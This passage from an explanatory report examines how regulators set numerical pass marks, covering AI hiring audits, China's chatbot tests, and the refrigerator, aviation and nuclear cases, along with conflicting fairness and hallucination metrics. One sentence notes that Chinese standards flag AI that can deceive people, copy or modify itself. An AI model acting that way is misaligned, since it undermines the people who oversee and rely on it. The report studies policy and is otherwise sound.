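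The employer has to publish the figure from the audit but may keep using the tool. The city specifies how to calculate the figure and penalizes employers that skip the audit. But as Piorkowski and colleagues noted, the law sets no threshold for compliance, and it doesn't specify what qualifications the auditors need.

The city could have used the pass mark in US employment guidelines, which since 1978 have included a "four-fifths rule" based on the same ratio. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, agencies generally treat this as evidence that the selection method harms that group. The tool in the example has a ratio of 0.70 and would have to pick 48 women instead of 42 to reach 0.80.

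Even the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. An employer whose ratio falls below 0.80 has not automatically broken the law, and can argue that its hiring method predicts who will do the job well. The ratio is also unreliable when there are few applicants. If an employer hires five out of ten men and four out of ten women, the ratio is 0.80. If it hires one fewer woman, the ratio drops to 0.60.

Local Law 144 suggests that regulators may not set a pass mark even when they have a metric. The city had the impact ratio and a familiar value to compare it with, but still chose disclosure. Part of the reason may be that the impact ratio doesn't show whether the tool picked the right people. An eye specialist can establish whether a patient has a disease, but there is no comparable way to establish who should have got the job. The impact ratio is also only one of many measures of fairness, some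 of which conflict.

Singapore also set no pass mark when it experimented with AI testing. In 2022, Piorkowski and colleagues described a pilot there meant to give regulators experience with quantitative assessments, which they could build into future rules. The pilot grew into AI Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit that Singapore later made open source. A company can use it to measure properties such as fairness and robustness in its own models and produce a report. The toolkit doesn't define how fair or robust a model has to be, so readers of the report must decide whether the results are good enough.

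### What makes a pass mark possible

Regulators have set the firmest pass marks for narrow tasks. An automatic emergency brake has one function, and a regulator can describe the situations in which it has to work. IDx-DR checks for one disease in one kind of image. Automated parking is easier to regulate than automated driving because the vehicle is slow and the setting is simple.

In these cases, failure is also easy to define. People who disagree about AI in general can still agree that the car hit the pedestrian or that the patient had the disease. Regulators can usually also compare the system with human performance. The EU could derive its fatality rate from accidents involving human drivers, and specialists have long diagnosed diabetic eye disease without AI. Without such a comparison, it would be hard to judge whether a limit of one death in 10 million hours is strict or lenient.

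NHTSA, the European approval authorities and the FDA were deciding which products could go on sale long before those products contained AI. They already had test procedures, staff and legal powers, and could treat the software as a new component in a familiar kind of product.

China has set several pass marks for chatbots, even though a general-purpose chatbot has few of these advantages. Its users may ask it for legal advice, computer code, a poem or help with a chemistry problem, and a single error rate across all these tasks would mean little. People disagree about what it should say on many subjects. It has no obvious human equivalent, and most countries have no agency that approves chatbots before release.

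### China's pass marks for chatbots

Two documents set out China's tests. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Both list the same 31 risks, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, discriminating by sex or age, infringing copyright and invading privacy.

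A company writes a bank of questions that covers all 31 risks, and updates it at least once a month. It puts a random sample of the questions to its model and counts the answers that contain none of the risks. It uses two more banks to test whether the model refuses the right questions. The bank and sample sizes in the table are minimums.

| What the test checks | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
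|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers |
| The model refuses forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers allowed questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The two refusal tests work like sensitivity and specificity. A model that refused every question would score perfectly on the forbidden ones and fail on the allowed ones. The allowed questions must also cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question on a sensitive topic.

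Training data must meet pass marks as well. People must inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96% of them free of the listed risks. If more than 5% of the material from a source is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not train on that source.

The test procedure makes these numerical limits weaker than they look. Each company writes its own questions, and 90% is easier to reach with easy questions. The pass mark also applies to all the risks together. The question bank needs only 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. A model could answer all 150 questions on three of these risks badly and still score about 92.5% on a 2,000-question bank if it did well on the rest.

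The 2024 document also doesn't specify whether the authorities must reject a service that misses a requirement. Companies submit an assessment report when they register a service with the authorities. They may carry out the assessment themselves, with the signatures of senior managers. A company that misses a requirement has to explain why and, if its measures fell short, how it will fix them. The report then concludes that the requirements are "partially met".

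The 2025 standard is less strict in some respects. The 90% mark is in its main text, but the sizes of the question banks and the two refusal rates are in an appendix labelled "for reference". A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes the whole document as a recommended standard. Companies still have a good reason to follow it, because it is meant to support registration. However, its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thought it unclear how far China could enforce the stricter measures while Chinese AI companies were competing so hard.

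China could set these marks because it did not need the agreement that other regulators rely on. The first group of risks covers violations of "socialist core values", such as harming the national image. No experiment could show whether an answer does that. The state decides, and companies have to apply its view when they mark their models' answers. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* describes an earlier draft of the 2025 standard as focused mainly on content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Some of the other risks, such as leaking personal information, would be on many countries' lists. But a government that allows open disagreement about politics could not easily fix the right answers to political questions, so it could not copy the political part of the test.

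The 2024 document also tells companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no question bank or pass mark for these risks, so here China's rules are as qualitative as everyone else's. The government can declare which statements about Chinese history are acceptable, but it can't settle by decree whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

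## How did older industries arrive at their numerical limits?

Regulators of refrigerators, aircraft and nuclear reactors had to do research before setting limits, unlike the Chinese officials who set pass marks for political answers. The regulators needed to know how much electricity a refrigerator uses in a real kitchen, how often aircraft crash, and how a reactor might melt. About three years passed between the first American work on energy labels and California's first limits for refrigerators. The United States took almost thirty years to get from its first full-scale nuclear plant to a numerical safety goal for nuclear power.

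### Refrigerators

The average American refrigerator's electricity use rose from less than 400 kWh a year in 1947 to more than 1,800 in 1974, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *How your refrigerator has kept its cool over 40 years*. Officials worried about the electricity system as a whole. *Appliance and Equipment Efficiency Standards* (Nadel and Goldstein, 1996) traces the idea of limits to the 1965 blackout in the northeastern United States and to arguments in California about where to build new power plants. People were discussing limits before the oil embargo of October 1973, but the embargo made them urgent.

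The federal government started with energy labels for household appliances. In April 1973 President Nixon called for a voluntary labelling programme, and the job went to the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. In the programme's first full year, the bureau had a team of six and a budget of about $375,000 (McGuire and Vadelund, 1975, *Voluntary Labeling Program for Household Appliances and Equipment to Effect Energy Conservation*). A label is only useful if its figure means the same thing on every product. Refrigerators had no such figure, because their manufacturers didn't all belong to one trade association and had no common basis for their performance data.

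Some data suggested that a refrigerator kept shut in a 90 °F room would use about as much energy as one in an average home. Before anyone relied on this convention, the bureau ran five freezers and refrigerator-freezers both under the test conditions and in simulated home use, and measured the energy use of 24 more in people's homes. With some adjustment, the results matched closely enough for a label.

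A refrigerator was a fairly easy case because it does one thing, all day, in much the same way in every house. Even so, the bureau delayed its proposal by three months, to the last day of 1974, while it worked out how to account for the small heaters that many models used to keep moisture off the outside of the cabinet. Washing machines were harder. People use them in very different ways, and the team struggled to describe a washing machine's "output" in terms that a buyer would understand.

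The draft label rules also allowed for error. A label would count as wrong only if two units of the same model failed the check, which for energy meant using more than 110% of the labelled figure. By then, labels alone may already have been changing products. Labelling had begun with room air conditioners, and the average efficiency of one common type rose by 6.5% during 1974. The bureau thought this might be partly a response to the programme, and one year's figures don't seem to support a stronger claim.

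In 1975 Congress established federal test procedures, labels and energy targets by law, according to the Department of Energy's *History and Impacts*. The targets were voluntary, but a 1974 California law had already created a state energy commission with the power to set binding limits. The commission chose refrigerators, freezers and air conditioners as its first products. Its *Socioeconomic impact study. Appliance Efficiency program* examined whether the proposed limits would do significant social or economic harm. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project dates the refrigerator limits to 1976, while National Geographic's *New fridge standards take effect Monday* gives 1978. The limits may have been adopted in the earlier year and enforced from the later one.

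National limits took another decade for political reasons. By the early 1980s the law required the Department of Energy to set mandatory limits if they would save a significant amount of energy. The Reagan administration opposed them on principle. In 1983 the department forecast that the market would deliver large savings by itself, and proposed limits so weak that the extra savings didn't count as significant, so it set none. Nadel and Goldstein call this the "no-standard standard". The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged it in court and won.

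Meanwhile California had adopted much stricter limits, and by 1986 five other states had limits on at least one product. Manufacturers had fought almost every proposal, but they disliked rules that varied by state even more, as the federal *History of Federal Appliance Standards* explains. They offered to accept national limits if federal law overrode most state limits. Congress passed the resulting bill in under three months, and President Reagan signed it in 1987. The law contained the numerical limits themselves and a timetable for reviewing them.

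The first federal limits on refrigerators' energy use took effect in 1990. Stricter ones followed in 1993, 2001 and 2014, according to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *Refrigerators and Freezers*, and another round is due in 2029 and 2030. The average new refrigerator used 1,726 kWh a year in 1972 and 653 kWh in 1994, a fall of 62%. The Project, which campaigns for such limits, says new models now use about a quarter of the energy of those sold in 1972 and hold almost 30% more.

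Nadel and Goldstein found that the largest efficiency improvements came close to the dates when new limits took effect, and that progress nearly stopped once manufacturers had met the latest limit. This is reasonably good evidence that the limits caused much of the improvement, though rising electricity prices and power companies' rebates for efficient appliances also contributed.

Regulators could keep lowering the limit on refrigerators' energy use because they had a stable way to measure it. Yashar's *Measuring and Rating the Performance of Domestic Refrigerating Appliances* lists repeatable and reproducible results as the first requirement for a test method. The air in the test chamber must stay within 0.6 °C of the set temperature and move at less than 0.25 metres per second. When the Department of Energy changed the test procedure in 2021, it also adjusted the limits so that the new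 measurement alone would not change whether a product complied (Federal Register, 2021).

The Department of Energy (2014) lists the parts of its programme as testing, labelling, limits, and certification and enforcement, which is roughly the order in which they appeared. The people who chose the limits had an advantage over AI regulators because they had to judge only what was technically feasible and worth the cost, not how many deaths were acceptable.

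### Aviation

Early aircraft rules contained no probabilities for system failures. Regulators asked whether an aircraft could survive the failure of any one part, which engineers could answer by checking each part in turn. As systems grew more complex, the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, began in 1970 to require manufacturers to consider several failures at once. The FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982) gives this history. Any aircraft will crash if enough of its parts fail together, so under the new rule someone had to decide which combinations of failures were too unlikely to consider.

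British regulators worked out a numerical limit in the 1960s for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains their reasoning. Severe accidents from all causes were happening about once per million flight hours. The regulators roughly estimated that one in ten of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so they concluded that such accidents should happen less than once per 10 million flight hours.

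That left a practical problem. To check a design against the total, a manufacturer would have had to add up every hazard on the aircraft, which proved onerous. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 *catastrophic failure conditions*. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of broken parts leads to it. They gave each condition an equal share of the total:

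(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

In aviation, the limit for a catastrophic system failure is one in a billion per flight-hour, or 10^-9. Of the three figures used to derive it, only the accident rate came from anything like a record. The share of accidents caused by aircraft systems, one-tenth, was a rough estimate, and the number of possible catastrophic failures per aircraft, 100, was an assumption that made the arithmetic manageable. The FAA adopted the limit in 1982 and has kept it on the grounds that aircraft designed to it, and to the engineering rules that accompany it, have been acceptably safe in service. The limit's authority therefore comes more from decades of use than from its derivation.

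The limit also applies to each condition separately. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all, a single condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring. With 100 such conditions, the fleet would have about nine accidents. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

Less severe failures have looser limits, each a hundred times looser than the next:

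| Severity | Typical effects | Highest probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | An overwhelmed crew, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | At least two deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

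The FAA's rule includes the word "about" because its numerical limits are approximate. In 1982 the agency described its probability ranges as goals and let them overlap, because probability estimates are inexact. It now accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

Manufacturers cannot test an aircraft for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so they measure how often individual parts fail and combine the results. Suppose a part fails once in a million hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its backup has already failed without anyone noticing. The chance of losing both is 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion per hour. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A fire or a burst tyre could destroy both parts, and a mechanic could make the same mistake on each, so the FAA expects separate studies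 of these possibilities.

The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure before it approves an aircraft. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. The FAA will also reject a figure of one in a billion if experience suggests that the failure can happen. It considers the errors of crews and mechanics infeasible to quantify, so it relies on tests and specialist judgement. It exempts some cabin safety equipment from the probability rules because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds. That equipment must instead have particular design features or be shown to be reliable in other ways.

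Software is the largest exception. Engineers can measure how many hours a mechanical part lasts before it wears out, but a software error is present from the start and has no effect until particular inputs trigger it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) states that it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors that may remain after development and testing. The agency therefore left software out of the probability calculations and relied on DO-178, guidance from an aviation standards body on how to develop and check airborne software.

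Under DO-178, the manufacturer works out what would happen if the software failed, and must follow a more demanding process when the consequences would be worse. The current version has five levels, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D. One level A objective requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Although DO-178 is part of aviation's well-known numerical safety regime, it regulates the development process and does not produce a failure rate.

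*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes a version of aviation certification for AI, states that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was due to a failure of software certified under DO-178. That is true only in a narrow sense. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The flight-control software had worked as specified, so a careful development process did not prevent the crashes. The flaw was in the specification, which let the software push the nose down based on one faulty sensor. Congress responded with a law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance accordingly stresses that manufacturers must document how quickly they expect pilots to react.

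### Nuclear power

American nuclear regulators began with engineering rules. Every plant had to withstand a list of accidents, including a break in the largest cooling pipe. It also needed several barriers between the fuel and the public, and backups in case any one component failed. Some of these rules included numbers. From 1974, for instance, the metal tubes around the fuel could not exceed 2,200 °F in a loss-of-coolant accident. But no rule gave the probability of a disaster, and regulators could not have said how much risk remained at a plant that met them all.

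Nuclear regulators could not use aviation's method because there was no record of reactor disasters from which to take a rate. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked a team under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor regulation, published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophe in a complex engineered system. Estimating the chance of a disaster by breaking it into smaller events and combining their probabilities is called *probabilistic risk assessment*.

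A *fault tree* works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. For example, a reactor might have two emergency pumps, either of which could cool the core alone. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and both need a power supply that fails once in 10,000. The core gets no cooling if both pumps fail (1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000) or if the power fails (also 1 in 10,000). The total chance of losing cooling is about 2 in 10,000.

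An *event tree* runs forwards from an initial event. Say that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. The emergency cooling then fails 2 times in 10,000, according to the fault tree. If the core melts, the containment building fails to hold the radioactive material in one case out of ten. The yearly chance of a release by this route is

(1 / 1,000) × (2 / 10,000) × (1 / 10) = 1 / 50,000,000

The method's main attraction is that it lets engineers estimate the chance of an event too rare to observe, such as one that happens once in 50 million years, from failures they can count, such as pumps failing to start. Its weakness is that the answer depends on the tree being complete. If the analyst overlooked a maintenance error that disabled both pumps once in 1,000 times, the true chance of a release would be six times higher. In March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work, a worker at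 the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment at once.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most melts would harm few people. The study's executive summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk from other dangers. It put the chance of a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people at about one in a million per year, the same as for a meteorite strike that killed as many.

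Critics objected to how confidently the study stated these figures. The commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The group supported the method and wanted regulators to use it more. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it judged the error bounds to be "greatly understated". In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

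Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. American commercial reactors had by then accumulated fewer than 500 reactor-years of operation. At the estimated rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt that early was at most 2.5%. A single accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but this one was consistent with the review group's complaint.

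The accident nevertheless improved the study's reputation. Engineering rules had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and Three Mile Island involved both. The fault trees had been more useful for finding a plant's weak points than for estimating its total risk.

The commission then spent several years considering how safe reactors needed to be. Koessler and colleagues cite its 1983 work as an example of public consultation on a risk threshold. The commission published its safety goals in August 1986. For people living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For those within about ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the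 cancer risk from all other causes.

Around 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the first goal allows an added risk of 5 in 10 million. The yearly risk of dying of cancer was around 2 in 1,000, so the second allows 2 in a million. The commission had no safe level of reactor risk to start from, so it took the risks that people already lived with and allowed nuclear power to add at most a thousandth to them.

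The goals were still hard to use, because the number of deaths depends on the weather, the local population and how quickly people evacuate. The commission's staff therefore used simpler measures, based on events that would come before any deaths. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large early release of radioactive material less than once in 100,000. If 100 reactors were exactly at the core damage limit, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 1% a year.

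Koessler and colleagues want to derive AI capability thresholds from risk thresholds in the same way. They found this approach uncommon in other industries and gave US nuclear regulation as an exception. But the US derivation depended on a model of how core damage leads to deaths, built over years of study. The safety goals are also not licence conditions. When an operator wants to change a plant, the regulator considers the effect on core damage and also checks that backups and safety margins remain.

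After a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, Britain's Health and Safety Executive published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988. It proposed two risk levels, whereas the American goals had one. Koessler and colleagues report that, under the current version, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In the 1980s, a British person's yearly chance of dying in a road accident was roughly 1 in 10,000.

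Between the two levels, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or *ALARP*. This means making improvements until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth. The idea comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway gave way. The court held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice it required was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

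As an example of how ALARP might work in practice, suppose a plant exposes each of 2,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000, which lies between the two levels. A new filter would halve that risk, preventing 0.01 deaths a year, or 0.4 over 40 years. If the regulator values a life at £2 million, the filter's benefit is £800,000. The operator can refuse to install it only if the cost is *grossly* larger than the benefit, so it would have to install the filter at £1 million but could refuse at £50 million. At £5 million, the two sides could reasonably disagree. The calculation limits the dispute to cases like this, which are left to judgement, and that may be why the approach has lasted.

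### The steps they had in common

All three industries went through similar steps, although they did not go through them in the same way.

| Step | Refrigerators | Aviation | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record | Electricity use since the 1940s | Accidents per flight-hour | Failures of pumps, valves and other parts |
| An agreed unit | kWh a year | Failure conditions per flight-hour | Deaths per year, core damage per reactor-year |
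| A repeatable check | Laboratory test | Parts data and calculation | Fault trees and event trees |
| A baseline | Models already on sale | The accident rate of the 1960s | Everyday risks of death |
| A limit | 1976 in California, 1987 nationally | 1982 in the US | 1986 in the US, 1988 in Britain |
| Revision | Four rounds of tighter limits since 1987 | Same value, revised rules around it | Working limits on core damage and releases |

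Refrigerators are the only case in which a test measures the regulated quantity directly. The aviation and nuclear figures come from calculations, which another engineer can repeat but nobody can confirm by waiting for the event. These figures are weaker evidence, so regulators in both industries kept their older rules about backups and single failures when they adopted probabilities. They used the probabilities to find where those rules were too lax or too strict.

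Experience in aviation and nuclear power doesn't support the view, sometimes expressed by AI's critics, that process rules are a sign of an immature field and that numbers will later replace them. After more than forty years with a limit of one in a billion, the FAA still regulates software by process, because it has no good way to measure how often software will fail. A large AI model is software that developers train instead of writing line by line, so they know even less about its errors. AI regulators are therefore unlikely to be able to give up process rules before aviation regulators do.

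Most of these steps are in place for narrow AI products such as driverless vehicles, but far fewer are in place for frontier models. The state laws now require developers to report critical incidents, so a record is beginning to form, but it contains no catastrophe of the size those laws describe.

Nuclear regulators also lacked a record of disasters, so they counted the failures of individual parts instead. That will be harder with AI. As Jackson and colleagues point out, probabilistic risk assessment assumes that analysts can mostly identify in advance how a system might fail, and this assumption fits poorly with a language model that millions of people use for every sort of task. The failure rates of a reactor's pumps are known, but nobody has a comparable list of steps and failure rates for a plot to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help.

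An AI regulator could find a baseline the way the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, at least for deaths. Reactors, like general-purpose models, had no human equivalent, so the commission compared their risks with the ordinary risks of death. Revisions to the limit would not be hard to arrange either, since California already requires yearly recommendations on its compute threshold.

A more basic problem is that regulators have no agreed unit for harm from AI. They can count training operations, but the count doesn't measure harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) found no common definition or scale for intolerable AI risks. The paper's list of such risks includes biological weapons, cyberattacks, deception, discrimination and economic disruption. A regulator could express some of these as deaths per year and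 others in dollars, but a discriminatory hiring tool may cause neither deaths nor financial losses. The energy officials of 1973 had to work out how to measure kilowatt-hours fairly, but they all agreed that they wanted to reduce kilowatt-hours.

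## Why is there no agreement on what to measure?

Researchers and regulators disagree about which harms from AI matter most, whether to test a model by itself or the product that people use, and which metric fits a given harm. Better research could settle part of this disagreement, but not the part that is about values.

### Which harm, and in which system?

No single unit measures all the harms that people want AI regulation to prevent. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) lists ten kinds, including faulty computer code, biased bail decisions, job losses, carbon emissions and an engineered pandemic.

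Piorkowski and colleagues proposed a shorter list: accuracy, fairness, privacy, explainability, and robustness against attackers who feed a model misleading inputs. They picked risks that an assessor can measure with only the model and its data. The list is a practical start, but it leaves out the misuse and loss of control that the American state laws on frontier models mainly address.

Efforts to reduce one harm can also make another harder to measure. To check a system for racial bias, an agency needs to know people's race, but US privacy law requires federal agencies to collect as little personal data as possible. Guha and colleagues report that 21 of 25 agencies cited data problems as an obstacle when a presidential order required them to look for racial disparities in their work.

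People who agree on which harm to measure may still test different things. They can test the model, the product built on it (with its search tools, filters and instructions), or the product as people use it. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of misinformation. An assessor can find factual errors by reading a model's answers, but needs experiments with people to learn whether anyone believes the errors, and a study of the wider systems around the model to learn how far the errors spread.

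The choice of test can change the result a great deal. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues) describes a pilot in which NIST tested seven applications from five organisations, using fixed prompts, attacks by people trying to make the application misbehave, and ordinary use. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, NIST (2025) gave a meal-planning application 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.39 under attack and 2.80 in ordinary use. For the other two applications in the published example, the fixed prompts produced the lowest of the three scores. A few awkward requests may explain much of the meal planner's high score, because its fixed prompts were just eight questions about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one from someone who wanted the food as raw as possible.

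### Fairness and its 70 metrics

Piorkowski and colleagues counted more than 70 metrics for fairness alone, and these can conflict. Suppose a company uses an AI system to choose people for interview from two groups of 1,000 applicants each, with 500 qualified people in group A and 200 in group B. The system finds 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified. It therefore selects 500 people from group A, of whom 400 are qualified, and 200 from group B, of whom 160 are. The system is fair by both of these metrics, but it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails a metric that requires equal selection rates.

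The system treats the groups identically by those two measures, but it selects 50% of group A and only 20% of group B. It also selects 20% of the unqualified people in group A (100 of 500) and 5% of those in group B (40 of 800), so an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

The gap follows from arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that amounts to this:

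w = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) / r] × f

Here w is the share of unqualified people whom the system wrongly selects, p is the share of the group that is qualified, r is the share of selected people who are qualified, and f is the share of qualified people whom the system selects. In the example, r and f are 0.8 for both groups, so the last two terms multiply to 0.2. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so w is 20% for A and 5% for B. If the system makes some mistakes and p differs between the groups, r, f and w cannot all be the same for both groups.

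The company could instead make something else equal between the two groups. The table shows what would have to change in group B if the selections from group A stayed the same.

| What the company makes equal | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of selections that are right | 400 qualified, 100 unqualified | 160 qualified, 40 unqualified | Unqualified people are selected 20% of the time in A and 5% in B |
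| Chances of selection for equally qualified people | 400 qualified, 100 unqualified | 160 qualified, 160 unqualified | Selections are right 80% of the time in A and 50% in B |
| Selection rates | 400 qualified, 100 unqualified | At best, 200 qualified, 300 unqualified | Selections are right 80% of the time in A and at most 40% in B |

A regulator that set a numerical limit on any one of these metrics would be settling a moral question. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". An employer may want the applicants it selects to be equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they come from. An applicant may think that equally qualified people should have the same chance of being selected. Someone who believes that group B has fewer qualified people because of past discrimination may want equal selection rates, at least for a time.

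The same conflict arose over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova found that the data supported both claims. In these data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. At those rates, even a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups, and that caught the same share of reoffenders in each, would wrongly rate Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not.

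Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Of the people who receive a score of 30%, about 30% in each group should turn out to reoffend (and likewise for every other score).
- People who do reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
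- People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the system predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so replacing the software with human judges would not avoid the problem.

Allowing small violations of the fairness criteria can ease this conflict when the groups are similar. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites an empirical study in which several criteria became roughly achievable this way, especially with more accurate models. If 220 people in group A were qualified instead of 500, the system would wrongly select 5.6% of group A's unqualified members, against 5% in group B, and few people would object to that difference. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only when prediction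 is nearly perfect or the groups' rates are nearly equal, so small tolerances would not help much with groups as different as those in the example.

All these calculations assume that the company knows who is qualified. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study in which researchers adjusted hiring data so that the groups had equal success rates. The usual metrics then showed parity, but the researchers still found a gap of about 10% when they checked against data from a separate discrimination audit.

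People who agree on one idea of fairness still have to decide whether to measure the gap between groups as a difference or a ratio. Suppose one employer selects 50% of men and 40% of women, and another selects 4% of men and 2% of women. The first has the larger difference (ten percentage points against two), but the second has the lower ratio of women's selection rate to men's (0.5 against 0.8). *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the two methods can identify different groups as the worst treated.

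Asking the people affected may not produce a single metric either. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants matched fairness metrics to personal characteristics in a system's data. In 28 of their 128 choices, they wanted a custom metric instead of one on the researchers' list. Ten participants each used three different metrics.

So a regulator that wants a limit on unfairness has to choose a metric without waiting for consensus. New York City chose selection rates for its hiring audits. By that measure, the system in the example has a ratio of 0.40, half the minimum under the four-fifths guideline, although it is equally accurate for both groups by two other measures. Guha and colleagues warn that companies often meet the four-fifths figure by removing data that correlate with race or sex, which may discard the best predictor of job performance. They also warn against requiring only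 that a system "does not discriminate", because companies would interpret this in very different ways. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) adds that if the suppliers of a hiring product's components each use a different definition of fairness, the finished product may satisfy none of them.

### What makes a metric usable

Some metrics are better than others regardless of one's values. Piorkowski and colleagues say a metric should be *reliable* (it gives the same value for the same system whoever measures it), *valid* (it measures what it is supposed to), *significant* (a difference in the score reflects a meaningful difference in risk), *applicable* to different types of model, and *monotonic* (the score improves when the model does).

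The "hallucination rate" of language models shows how hard it is to have all five. Models hallucinate when they confidently state something false. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to 36 models, and told them that it was better to decline than to answer wrongly. The hallucination rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

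In other words, it is how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer.

The metric seems fairly reliable. When the researchers ran the test ten times on a sample of models, a related overall score hardly changed. But another AI model marked the answers, so a laboratory that used a different marker might get different results. The metric applies to any model that can answer a written question, which includes chatbots but not, for instance, braking systems.

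It also shows significant differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49 of every 100 questions and Grok 4 to about 39. How much more risk the extra wrong answers create depends on what people do with them.

Validity is more doubtful, because the models had no search tools and were explicitly encouraged to decline, and many people use chatbots under neither condition. "Hallucination rate" also has more than one definition. One of the rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026) is a share of only the questions that the model answered. Suppose that one model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, gets 90 wrong, and declines 10. Another gets 100 right, gets 300 wrong, and declines 600. By the AA-Omniscience formula, the first model's rate is 90% and the second's is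 33%. As a share of questions answered, the rates are 9% and 75%, which reverses the ranking. A law that capped "the hallucination rate" without giving a formula would leave it unclear which models complied.

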